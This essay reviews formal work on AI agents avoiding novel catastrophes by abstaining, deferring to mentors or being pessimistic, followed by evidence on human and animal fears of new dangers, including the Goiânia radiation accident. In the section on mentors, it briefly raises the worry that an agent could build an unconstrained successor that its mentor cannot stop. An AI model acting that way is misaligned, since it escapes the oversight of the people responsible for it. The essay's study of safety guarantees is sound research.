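The first impossibility theorem is about agents that explore without regard to distance. Suppose half of all situations lie at a distance between 1 and 2, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. Each band adds at least 0.5 to the average distance, and there are infinitely many bands, so the average is infinite. If the payoff falls at the full rate $L$, an agent that always commits in its first round has infinite expected regret, even though the typical first round does little damage. Standard algorithms for this kind of problem begin by trying every option once. Waiting a fixed number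 of rounds first, or committing only with some fixed probability, still leaves the expected regret infinite.

The other theorem shows the limits of caution. Every situation now lies at distance $T$, where $T$ is also the number of rounds. Committing yields either 1 point in every round or $1 - LT$ points in every round, and an agent that never commits never learns which. With $L = 2$ and $T = 10$, that agent forgoes 10 points if committing is good. An agent that commits even once loses at least 19 points if committing is bad. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected regret is 5 for never committing and at least 9.5 for committing. Both figures grow in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm can make the average regret per round shrink to zero.

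The theorem depends on the distance growing with the number of rounds. If situations stayed at distance 10 for a million rounds, it would be worth risking 19 points once to find out whether the agent can collect a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. Nothing can make up for death or extinction in this way, so the case for caution is probably stronger than the model implies.

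### A boundary around the familiar

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin. It divides the ball into small cubes and keeps a running average of the payoffs in each one. It commits in a cube until the average, plus an allowance for chance and for variation within the cube, drops below zero. For a million rounds the radius is about 13.8, so with $L = 2$ the worst single loss is about 28 points, which is bad but recoverable over that many rounds. The algorithm is fairly bold inside the ball, where it commits by default, and nearly all of its caution comes from abstaining outside it.

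If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero. The bound on total regret is the sum of two terms. The first comes from learning inside the ball and grows as $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, multiplied by a power of $\ln T$ and by a factor that rises with $L$ and with the noise in the payoffs. The second comes from abstaining outside the ball and equals $T$ times the chance that a situation falls there. The bound gets much weaker as the number of dimensions $n$ rises. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, $T^{11/12}$ is about 316,000, and the logarithmic factor makes the bound far larger than a million. The guarantee is therefore informative mainly for situations that a few numbers can describe.

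The algorithm needs a safe default, a measure of distance, the value of $L$, the noise level and the number of rounds, but no list of hazards. An outer loop that supplied these would give the agent a danger prior that covers hazards absent from every environment the loop sampled. This counts against the strong form of the claim, at least in principle. But an outer loop that estimates $L$ from the selection environment is extrapolating, and the guarantee fails in any new region where payoffs change faster than they did before.

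### Asking for help

An agent can sometimes learn about a danger from a mentor, meaning a person or trusted policy that chooses an action on request. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose payoff in each round is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these payoffs, so a risk of 0.1% per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. A low average risk per round therefore isn't enough, and the agent has to bring down its total risk.

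The mentor follows a fixed policy and shows what it would do in the current situation. It need not act optimally or explain its choices. Its answers are useful in other situations because of an assumption called local generalization, which resembles Liaw and Plaut's. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking that action in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. The difference in safety is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

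Even a perfect mentor can't protect an agent that asks too rarely. Imagine situations spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern. Over a million rounds the agent asks the mentor 1,000 questions, so it knows the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and gets about half of them wrong. It therefore makes about 450,000 wrong choices, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000. The mentor would have avoided it with certainty. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and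 the agent's approaches 1.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a closely similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the damage from each one. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero.

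In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward while their actions permanently change the situations they face. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and follows its own path. If the agent is in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven, everything the mentor earns there counts toward the agent's shortfall, which closes the loophole in asymptotic optimality. The average shortfall and the rate at which the agent asks for help still go to zero, though slowly. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the main factor in the bound on questions is about 534,000, and an agent that had to ask that often would still depend heavily on its mentor.

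All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the theorems show only that the agent won't do much worse. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that avoiding the application may be better where no reliably safe mentor exists.

### Pessimism about whatever has no precedent

An agent can be suspicious of anything that has never happened before, instead of measuring distance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes more. If the agent is 95% pessimistic, it takes its most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It sometimes hands control to a mentor. The probability that it does so depends on how much better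 the mentor might do, and goes to zero over time.

Suppose some event has never occurred. One of the agent's models agrees with the true world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, this model and the true one make the same predictions, so the agent's observations can't favour either. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the model stays in the set it considers, and any plan that immediately causes the event is worth zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan is worth zero, defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that as pessimism approaches 100%, so does the probability that the agent will never be the first to cause the event. The designers don't have to know how to describe the event, but a program has to be able to recognise it within the time and memory limits that define the agent's models.

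In the selection argument, reward functions that differ only outside the selection environment tie, so chance or the bias of the search determines behaviour there. The pessimistic agent's models tie in the same way, but its decision rule breaks the tie in favour of caution.

A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one toy example, the mentor tosses a fair coin each round, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

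Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that they could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is now the size of a loss and no longer a rate of change. Otherwise it maximises expected reward in the ordinary way. Take $L = 100$ and a familiar routine worth 0.9 per step. A new scheme has a 99% chance of paying 1 per step and a 1% chance of lasting ruin:

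$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

The scheme is worth about 0, so the agent stays with its routine. If the worst reward it could imagine were 0, the scheme would be worth 0.99 and the agent would try it. The name refers to this position, in which an agent already doing well has little to gain from anything new and much to lose.

There is also an override, in which a mentor takes over whenever the agent's best available plan has a predicted value of −1 or less. With $L = 100$, this happens by the time lasting ruin seems about 2% likely whatever the agent does.

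The agent estimates risk from a prior over every environment that a computer program could generate, where each extra bit of a program's length halves its weight. A program that amounts to "everything as before until this event first happens, then ruin" is short if the event is simple to describe. The agent therefore gives ruin a noticeable probability after any unprecedented event that is simple to describe, and a good record up to that point doesn't remove that probability.

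The safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognise. If $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$, the agent's reward-maximising policy never causes such an event before one of the mentors has done so. Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Ignoring $C$, $L$ must be at least about a million when $K = 20$ and about a billion when $K = 30$. One precedent may not be enough if $L$ is larger than the minimum. At 1,000 times the minimum, a mentor must have caused the event at least 36 times before the agent's own policy can do so.

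The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. It learns what the mentors know by following one of them for a stretch at random times, and the chance of starting a stretch falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. The safety override applies on a finite expected number of steps, but the bound on that number rises in proportion to $L$. With $L = 100$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 693,000 steps.

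No computer can run this agent, because its prior covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can work out what they all do. Ebtekar and Cohen offer it as an idealisation and suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they report no experiments. Cohen and Hutter consider only events that a program can recognise quickly, which makes their agent computable in principle, though it would still be extremely slow.

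### When doing nothing is fatal

Liaw and Plaut's results depend on abstaining being safe. Suppose that abstaining at distance 10 scores −50 instead of 0. Committing scores +1 or −19, which is better in both cases, so an algorithm that always abstains when far from anything familiar will choose the worst option every time. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation could be in this position. If the agent doesn't know what abstaining leads to, abstaining is another untried action, and the Heaven or Hell problem applies again.

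Any default the agent treats as safe is safe because of how the world has worked so far. For example, one of the deer mouse species tended to run from the looming shape and the other to freeze. Neither response is safe everywhere, and selection could favour only the one that had worked in each species' past.

Handing control to a mentor is a better default when the danger calls for action, provided the mentor knows what to do and has time to do it. In the models, the mentor always answers before the agent has to act. That assumption fails for a car half a second away from an unfamiliar obstacle, which has no time to wait for a mentor.

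Pessimism can also keep an agent from doing something beneficial that has no precedent. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, deflecting it would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first attempt to its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen say that the agent does not distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything beyond its mentors. Their safety theorem covers harm that the agent's own policy causes, but not harm that the agent fails to prevent.

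### The caution that mentors have

A human mentor's caution comes from evolution, culture and personal experience, and a trusted program's comes from its developers. If a hazard is new to the mentor too, asking for help passes the problem to a mentor who may be no better prepared.

But mentors can be safe without knowing why. Cohen and Hutter point out that some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated that a person would never stumble into them and might not recognise them as dangerous. An agent that doesn't go beyond its mentor's precedents avoids these too, whereas a list of the hazards the mentor knows about could miss them. Deferring to a mentor therefore protects against novel dangers that come from doing something unusual, but not when the world changes and the mentor's ordinary behaviour becomes dangerous, as when a well that everyone drinks from becomes contaminated.

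The first nuclear test is a harder case. An agent with Golden Handcuffs and a large enough $L$ would have left the decision to set off the bomb to its mentors. In July 1945 those would presumably have been the physicists at Los Alamos, and they went ahead. If the air had ignited, the safety theorem would still have held, because a mentor would have caused the event first. The protection came from the physicists' calculation, which the theorem does not supply.

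Ebtekar and Cohen raise two further difficulties. By the time a mentor takes over, the agent may have created a situation in which the mentor's usual habits are no longer safe. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, which the mentor may be unable to stop.

### Novelty that matters

An agent that is cautious about the unfamiliar has to recognise it, but the differences it can measure may not be the ones that matter. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray. A 3.1-millimetre spot is normally about as worrying as a 3-millimetre one, so treating them alike is reasonable. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly apply what it had learned about one spot to the other. A better representation would place the two far apart, but that requires a person to know, or an earlier process to have encoded, that the threshold matters.

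Their algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest relevant case, and the agent doesn't have to know how the representation works. But that distance must be exactly right, which they compare to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations, and no such detector exists. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without local generalization an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's policy is simple. The sweet poison from the selection argument shows how the distance can be wrong. For an animal that judges food by taste, the poison is at almost no distance from ripe fruit, so no amount of caution about the unfamiliar will stop the animal from eating it.

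The Golden Handcuffs agent needs no measure of distance, since it treats a moment as novel if a short program can pick it out from everything before. This avoids having to choose the right features but creates other problems. When the length of the agent's records reaches a large power of two, a very short program can identify that moment, so with a large enough $L$ the agent hands over to a mentor even though nothing important has happened. A catastrophe that takes 200 bits to describe falls under the guarantee only if $L$ is at least about $10^{60}$, and raising $L$ that far would also make the agent wary of every harmless novelty with an equally short description.

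## Laboratory, survey and accident evidence from people

Most real mentors would be people, so it matters which dangers people avoid without learning to. Human fears are also the usual evidence for the claim about danger priors. Road crashes kill about 1.3 million people a year and snakebites 80,000 to 140,000, yet snake phobia affects 2.6% of people and phobic fear of driving only 1.1% (Peléšková, Polák and colleagues, 2024, *Human emotional evaluation of ancestral and modern threats*). But phobias are extreme fears and don't always match what most people are afraid of.

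Biologists speak of an evolutionary mismatch when a trait that served an animal's ancestors well works badly because the environment has changed. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe several ways this can happen. A cue can become stronger or weaker, as when factories make food sweeter than ripe fruit. Something else can replace the cue, or the response to it can be harmful under new conditions. The cue can also be missing, which matters most for novel hazards. People have farmed for about 12,000 years, less than 1% of human existence, so selection has had little time to adapt them to anything more recent.

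In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that people are biologically prepared to fear whatever threatened their ancestors, so they should learn such fears quickly and lose them slowly. This preparation only makes the fear easier to learn, and some experience is still needed to set it off. Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka later went further and argued that the brain has a specialised "fear module" that reacts to ancient threats automatically, even before a person is aware of seeing anything. If they are right, pictures of snakes should produce stronger and more automatic reactions than pictures of guns.

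### Snakes, heights, guns and disease

*Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to two ancient threats (venomous snakes and heights) with responses to two threats classed as modern (firearms and airborne disease). Each of the 119 participants, about 30 per threat, viewed 28 photographs of one threat, alternating with photographs of leaves. Sensors on two fingers recorded the skin's electrical resistance, which falls within a few seconds when fear makes people sweat. Each picture stayed on screen for five seconds, and the next appeared only after the signal had settled. A change in resistance counted as a response if it began one to five seconds after the picture appeared. Afterwards, participants rated how much fear each threat picture had caused, from 1 to 7.

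| Photographs | Probability of a response | Average size of a response (kilohms) | Average fear rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights | 0.420 | 20.74 | 2.79 |
| Venomous snakes | 0.203 | 12.24 | 3.41 |
| Firearms | 0.188 | 11.23 | 3.16 |
| Airborne disease | 0.156 | 9.80 | 2.57 |
| Leaves | 0.122 | 9.79 | – |

At these rates, a participant would respond to about 12 of 28 pictures of heights, 6 of snakes, 5 of guns, 4 of disease and 3 of leaves. Participants responded to all four threats more often than to leaves, and to heights most often. Response rates for snakes, guns and disease did not differ reliably.

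Only heights and snakes produced larger responses than leaves, which looks more favourable to the fear module, but snakes and guns did not differ reliably on this measure either. Responses to snakes were just large enough to stand out from responses to leaves, and responses to guns were slightly too small. With only about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, so it doesn't show that snakes and guns are equally frightening. It does show that any advantage for snakes over guns is small compared with the gap between snakes and heights, which are both ancient threats. The kind of picture explained only about 6% of the variation in whether people responded, and adding differences between individuals raised this to 33%.

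One result fits an automatic reaction to snakes. People were more likely to respond to pictures of heights, guns and disease if they rated them as more frightening, but their responses to snakes were unrelated to their ratings. Štolhoferová and colleagues suggest that unconscious processing of the snakes influenced the skin more than the ratings. They can't confirm this, because every picture stayed on the screen long enough to be seen consciously. In earlier experiments, fearful participants' skin reacted to pictures of snakes and spiders flashed too briefly to notice, but people have also reacted to similarly brief pictures of guns pointed straight at them.

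Other experiments have not settled the matter. In *Snakes vs. Guns* (2021), Shapouri and Martin reviewed comparisons of ancient and modern threats, most of which used snakes and guns. According to Štolhoferová and colleagues, the review found no conclusive evidence of an advantage for either kind. Results can also differ between measures within a single experiment. In *Evolutionary and Modern Image Content Differentially Influence the Processing of Emotional Pictures* (2017), Dhum, Herwig and colleagues scanned the brains of 41 people. The amygdala, a structure closely involved in fear, responded more strongly to predators, snakes and spiders than to guns, knives and crashes. But the same people rated the modern pictures as more unpleasant (2.78 against 3.93 on a nine-point scale where 1 was the most negative) and both kinds as about equally arousing.

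Shapouri and Martin favour a different account, in which the amygdala responds to whatever is relevant to a person, pleasant or not. The inherited part would then be much broader than a list of ancient dangers, but less useful against a new danger, because a person would first have to learn that it was relevant.

### Fear of imagined situations

Peléšková and colleagues used written descriptions instead of photographs, asking 660 Czech speakers to imagine 60 situations and rate each for fear, disgust and anger on a seven-point scale. Among the situations meant to cause fear, the modern ones, such as car accidents and electricity, averaged 4.82. Snakes and heights averaged 4.33, and situations from a pandemic averaged 3.93. The theory of prepared fear would lead one to expect higher ratings for snakes and heights than for the modern situations.

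However, the situations were not equally dangerous. In one modern situation, the participant is a passenger in a car whose driver suddenly loses consciousness, while in one ancient situation, the participant is camping and sees a snake near the tent. A sensible person with no inherited fears would probably be more afraid in the car. Peléšková and colleagues also dropped situations that produced weak emotions in a pilot study, so the averages depend as much on which situations were chosen as on whether they were ancient or modern. The result shows that a modern danger can frighten people at least as much as an ancient one, but not that modern dangers generally do.

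Disgust, by contrast, was stronger for dirty toilets, worms and other ancient sources of infection (4.41) than for modern contamination, such as an oily film with a chemical smell on a river (3.17). The modern situations caused more fear (3.90) and anger (4.43) than disgust. People therefore didn't react to toxic chemicals and radioactivity as they do to rotten food, even though all of these can poison them. They were still worried, presumably because they had learned what such substances do.

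### Inherited, learned or shared

A high score for guns or car crashes could come from learning, since every adult has heard what they can do, or from something the new danger shares with an old one. Of the 28 gun photographs in the skin-resistance study, 23 showed a person holding the weapon, sometimes aiming at the camera, and hostile people are a very old danger. The disease pictures included people coughing and sneezing, which are also old cues. Some of the photographs classed as ancient dangers showed modern objects, because the heights included bridges and buildings.

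High scores for snakes and heights also do not show that people inherited those fears. Fear of heights appears relatively late in childhood, which suggests that the brain has to mature or that learning plays an important part. Heights produced the largest "ancient" effect in the study, but all the participants had lifelong experience of heights, whereas guns are uncommon in the Czech Republic.

The photographs also differed in how close the danger seemed. Štolhoferová and colleagues chose downward views that emphasised depth, sometimes with the tips of a pair of shoes at the bottom of the frame, but the snakes they showed were not attacking. An immediate danger may produce a stronger response than a distant one, however long that kind of danger has existed.

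The clearest test would be to raise children who never see or hear of snakes, as experimenters did with the deer mice and hawks, but nobody can do that. *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?* instead compares Somalis and Czechs. If people with such different surroundings rank snakes in the same order, the ranking is more likely to be inborn, though people in both countries may have picked up similar ideas about snakes from stories and films.

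*Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* comes closer to testing a novel hazard. African and European respondents ranked photographs of snakes from other continents. Both groups were most afraid of American pit vipers, which had average scores of 61.7 in Africa and 69.8 in Europe. The respondents' ancestors never lived alongside these snakes but did live alongside similar-looking vipers. If the fear of vipers is inborn, it carries over to American species.

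Fear carries over by appearance, which can mislead. Boas and pythons, which have no venom, came next, with 55.2 and 61.7. Australian elapids, which include some of the world's most venomous snakes, scored only 46.6 and 38.7. The main exceptions were the death adders, which have the thick body of a viper and ranked among the most feared snakes.

Fear of one danger doesn't always extend to similar dangers. Most spiders are harmless to people, so some researchers have suggested that the common fear of them is really a generalised fear of scorpions. Landová, Štolhoferová and colleagues (2023), in *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes*, had people search a screen for a target while a central picture of an animal distracted them. If the two fears were linked, people who were more afraid of spiders should also have been slower to respond when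 the distractor was a scorpion, but they were not.

The people who feared spiders more were slower when the distractor was a spider, but not reliably slower when it was a scorpion or a snake. They were also slower with crabs, though they did not rate crabs as frightening. Landová and colleagues suspect they mistook the crabs for spiders. The crab result is tentative, because the effect for crabs did not differ reliably from the effect for scorpions. The difference between spiders and scorpions was much clearer.

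The experiment tested how far an existing fear spreads, not its origin. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a fear of one hazard will extend to related hazards. Scorpions are related to spiders and often more dangerous, so a fear that spread according to danger should have extended to scorpions before crabs.

### The glowing powder in Goiânia

All these experiments used dangers that people could recognise. In September 1987, people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia encountered a danger they could not recognise. A private clinic had moved to new premises about two years earlier and left behind a machine for treating cancer with radiation. The machine held a steel capsule containing a salt of caesium-137, a strongly radioactive metal. The following account comes from *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), a reconstruction by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Brazilian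 experts.

Two men had heard that the derelict clinic contained valuable equipment. On 13 September they used a wheelbarrow to take home the part of the machine that held the capsule. Its shiny steel casing looked as if it might be valuable. Anyone standing a metre from the unshielded source would have absorbed about 4.6 grays of radiation in an hour, and the people who later died had absorbed between 4.5 and a little over 6. Nobody could see, hear or smell the radiation. Both men were vomiting on the day they took the part home, and they blamed something they had eaten. One of them went to a doctor, who gave the same explanation.

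The other man kept working on the part and pierced the capsule with a screwdriver. He thought the powder inside might be gunpowder and tried to light it. On 18 September he sold the pieces to the manager of a junkyard, who noticed that night that the capsule glowed blue. The manager thought the powder was pretty, and perhaps valuable like a gemstone or even supernatural. He took it into his house, and over the next three days neighbours and relatives came to look at it. People carried home fragments the size of rice grains, and several rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. A six-year-old girl handled fragments on the table while eating a meal with her family, and later died.

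The glow in Goiânia failed to warn people of the danger and also attracted them. The IAEA concluded that the interest it aroused significantly affected the course of the accident. A similar accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983 involved cobalt-60 and resulted in little contamination and no deaths. The IAEA thought that events in Goiânia might have gone much as they did in Ciudad Juárez without the glow and without a salt that dissolved and spread so easily.

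Nausea might have served as a warning, but the patients and their doctors blamed food. Throughout human history that has usually been a reasonable guess. Here it drew attention away from the capsule. As in one form of mismatch that Yong and colleagues describe, the response worked normally but led to the wrong conclusion under new conditions.

By 28 September, the junkyard manager's wife had seen so many people around her fall ill that she became convinced, correctly, that the powder was responsible. She and an employee bagged the remains of the source and took them by bus to the city's public health department, where she told a doctor that they were "killing her family". He left the bag on his desk for some time before moving it outside. The next day a visiting physicist approached the building with a borrowed radiation meter, which went off the scale while he was still some distance away.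 He assumed it was broken, fetched another and returned just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

She identified a new danger without an inborn cue or any knowledge of physics, by comparing what had happened to several people and finding what they had in common. But this kind of learning requires victims, and it came too late for her. Four people died, and 249 of the roughly 112,000 whom the authorities checked had contamination on or in their bodies.

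The accident is also evidence that wariness of the unfamiliar is not a reliable defence. None of the people who handled the powder had seen anything like it, and many of them came closer for that reason. One accident can't show how often this happens. If someone finds a strange capsule and leaves it alone, there is no accident to investigate, so accident reports will tend to feature people who acted on their curiosity.

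People reacted very differently once they knew about the radiation, although it had been there all along. Crowds went to the city's Olympic stadium for reassurance. Political and social pressure led the authorities to set evacuation limits at about a tenth of the lowest levels that international bodies recommended for intervention. The IAEA recommended considering a system of warning marks that the wider public would recognise. Such a mark would supply the cue that radiation lacks if people had learned its meaning or it resembled something they already feared.

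### Dread and the unknown

Surveys suggest that people are cautious about some general properties of hazards, not just about particular hazards. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including whether people take it on voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

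Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so two dimensions could summarise most of the pattern. The first is "dread risk", which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and that people fear on a gut level. The second is "unknown risk", which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made this framework widely known, and researchers have since applied it to subjects ranging from avian flu to financial decisions.

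*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the original study with 83 people recruited online in the United States. Participants who judged risk considered the chance of death, gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion. The ranking had hardly changed in almost 40 years, and the same two dimensions accounted for it, though dread had become more important. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) surveyed 382 people and added nine contemporary concerns, such as global warming and fake news. The two dimensions appeared again in the averaged ratings.

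This looks like a broad danger prior, since people can apply it to hazards that did not exist when Slovic and his colleagues began their work. But the averages may exaggerate how consistently individuals follow the pattern. When Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey analysed each person's ratings separately, they found only modest support for the two dimensions. They also found that people who saw large benefits in something tended to see little risk in it. An attractive new hazard might therefore worry people less than its novelty would suggest, which is roughly what happened with the glowing powder.

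The surveys also can't show that the caution is inborn, because the participants were adults who had heard about nuclear accidents and wars all their lives. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, nuclear power scored 64 for risk and X-rays scored 20, although both involve ionising radiation. Vaccinations also scored 20, and food colouring and preservatives scored 17. Being a product of modern technology was not enough to make something seem dangerous. The scores probably depend more on what people had heard about each technology and who controls it than on an instinct about unfamiliar things.

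A more basic limitation is that surveys ask people to rate items that someone has already identified as possible hazards. Nobody had done this for the visitors to the junkyard. They might well have given "an unknown radioactive substance" a high risk score, but to act on that judgment they would have needed to know that the blue powder was one. Dread may therefore affect how strongly people react to an identified danger but contribute little to identifying it.

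Dread is an unreliable guide to past harm. Motor vehicles scored 50 and smoking 56, both below nuclear power, even though each kills far more people every year. Other judgements were more sensible, with handguns scoring highest at 77 and bicycles and swimming scoring low. But past deaths are a poor standard for rare catastrophes, because a technology can have an excellent record for decades and then kill a great many people at once. It is therefore reasonable to give extra weight to hazards that could do this. The calculations about floods and freezes similarly supported valuing protection against shared disasters. The surveys do not establish whether people give such hazards the right amount of extra weight.

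Broad caution also produces false alarms. Yong and colleagues describe reactions that keep people away from possible sources of infection, such as coughing, foul smells and damaged skin. Missing an infection does more harm than avoiding a healthy person, so these reactions favor avoidance. They extend even to signs of old age and obesity, which aren't contagious, and may contribute to prejudice against strangers. A prior broad enough to respond to a new disease will probably also respond to many harmless things.

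The evidence from people supports the weak form of the claim. Fear of guns and cars is weak evidence against the strong form, because people could have learned it. Fear of foreign vipers is stronger evidence if it is inborn, because selection would then have prepared people for snakes their ancestors never met. But that protection would depend on the vipers resembling snakes their ancestors did meet. The caesium looked valuable, and people's inborn caution gave them no reason to keep away from it.

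## Animals and lineages facing dangers their ancestors never met

Animals allow a cleaner test of where caution comes from than people do. Some populations have lived without predators for thousands of years while related populations have lived with them, and biologists can measure how both respond to the same threat. If caution depends on the environment in which a population evolved, the populations without predators should be less cautious.

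### Tameness on islands

Charles Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk up to them. He thought they had lost their escape behaviour because running away takes effort and few predators live on such islands. Later evidence consisted mostly of anecdotes and studies of one or a few species, until *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) compared 66 lizard species from islands and continents.

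The analysis compared flight initiation distance, the gap between a lizard and an approaching person at the moment the lizard runs. It included only studies in which the person walked at a steady, slow pace, and it excluded populations that were used to people. Lizards flee sooner when they are larger or when someone approaches quickly, so the analysis adjusted for both. Island species let the person come closer than mainland species did. Among island species, flight initiation distance was shorter on islands farther from the mainland, as one would expect if mammalian predators rarely reach remote islands.

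Statistical models that included the lizards' family tree fitted the data worse than models that ignored it. This is evidence against the idea that island lizards came from families that were already tame, because close relatives should then flee at similar distances wherever they live. A bigger weakness of the study by Cooper and colleagues is that it used distance from the mainland as a stand-in for predators instead of counting them. A study of one species on 37 Greek islands, described in Innovations Report's *Predators and Isolation Shape the Evolution of ‘Island Tameness,’ Providing Conservation Insights*, accounted for predators directly. It found that the lizards fled sooner on islands with more kinds of predator, and later on islands that had been separate from the mainland for longer.

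These comparisons show that caution and predators tend to occur together, but not whether the lizards inherit their tameness or each one grows up tame because nothing has frightened it. *How to behave when marooned*, a 2022 review of island behaviour, notes that the mechanisms proposed in such studies are not necessarily demonstrated.

*High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports an exception. Researchers chased lizards on seven islands and the neighbouring peninsula, and 58.2% escaped on the islands, compared with 14.4% on the peninsula. The paper raises the possibility that people collecting specimens had made the island lizards wary. If so, the result is consistent with the rule, because human collectors had become part of the lizards' environment.

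### Prey that do not recognise a new predator

Tameness does little harm until a predator arrives. *What Need for Speed?* (2025) attributes at least 48 documented extinctions of island species to feral cats alone. Many island species also have small populations and nowhere else to go, so their tameness is probably only part of the explanation.

West (2017) distinguishes three ways prey can be naive. They may fail to recognise the predator, respond to it in the wrong way, or be "outgunned", meaning that their defences are too weak even when they use them. Lizards from islands without predators tend to sprint more slowly, so some of them would be vulnerable to a cat even if they recognised it at once.

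The lizard native to the Mediterranean island of Menorca and its islets seems to have the first problem. It reacted to the scent of snakes just as it did to an odourless control, and it has disappeared from the main island since people introduced new predators. *From tameness to wariness* also tested two lizard species that people had brought to Menorca. One responded to snake scent by moving slowly and waving its tail. The other shares the island with snakes but didn't respond, so living alongside a predator doesn't guarantee that prey will recognise its scent.

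The greater bilby, a burrowing Australian marsupial, has lived with dingoes for more than 3,000 years but with cats for only about 200. When researchers at a fenced reserve in South Australia put dog faeces outside bilbies' burrows, the animals often came only partway out. They were much less wary of cat faeces, according to Arid Recovery's *Prey Naivety*. But bilbies do not ignore cats entirely. *Housework or vigilance?* (2023) reports that they kept using burrows that a cat had visited but spent less time maintaining them for about five days.

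### Mayflies on asphalt

In these cases the animals lack an aversion. An evolutionary trap is worse, because a cue that used to lead animals to something good now leads them into harm.

The mayfly *Ephoron virgo* swarms over rivers on summer nights, and the females lay their eggs on the water. Light reflected off water is polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, in this case horizontally. Mayflies can use this polarisation to find water. Until recently the cue was very reliable, because few other large surfaces produced it.

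*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports mass swarming at a bridge over the Danube in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Females flying upstream follow the polarised light from the river until the bridge interrupts it. The street lamps attract them, and because the road reflects light much as water does, they lay their eggs on dry asphalt. Observers once recorded 1.5 million mayflies on an illuminated road surface in a single night.

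*Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* (2020) compared how often another mayfly species landed on three surfaces: smooth black plastic, which polarises light strongly; a matte black surface with a texture copied from rose petals, which hardly polarises light; and the same texture under glass. The mayflies landed most often on the smooth plastic, less often on the glass and hardly ever on the bare texture. They sometimes laid eggs on the test surfaces, although none was suitable for eggs, so they were responding to the polarised light and not to the conditions their young would need.

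Like the sweet poison, the road seems familiar, so wariness of the unfamiliar would not save these insects. They can't learn from the mistake either, since the adults live only a few hours. Selection could eventually favour any females that already reject asphalt and lay their eggs in the river.

### Fish that fear any new smell

The best evidence for a broad danger prior in animals comes from experiments on young fish and tadpoles. When a predator damages a fish's skin, the skin releases chemicals that other fish of the same species fear without having to learn to. In 2013 Brown, Ferrari and colleagues exposed fish and tadpoles to these alarm chemicals several times a day for four days. Afterwards the animals were frightened by any new smell, while animals kept in calm conditions were not.

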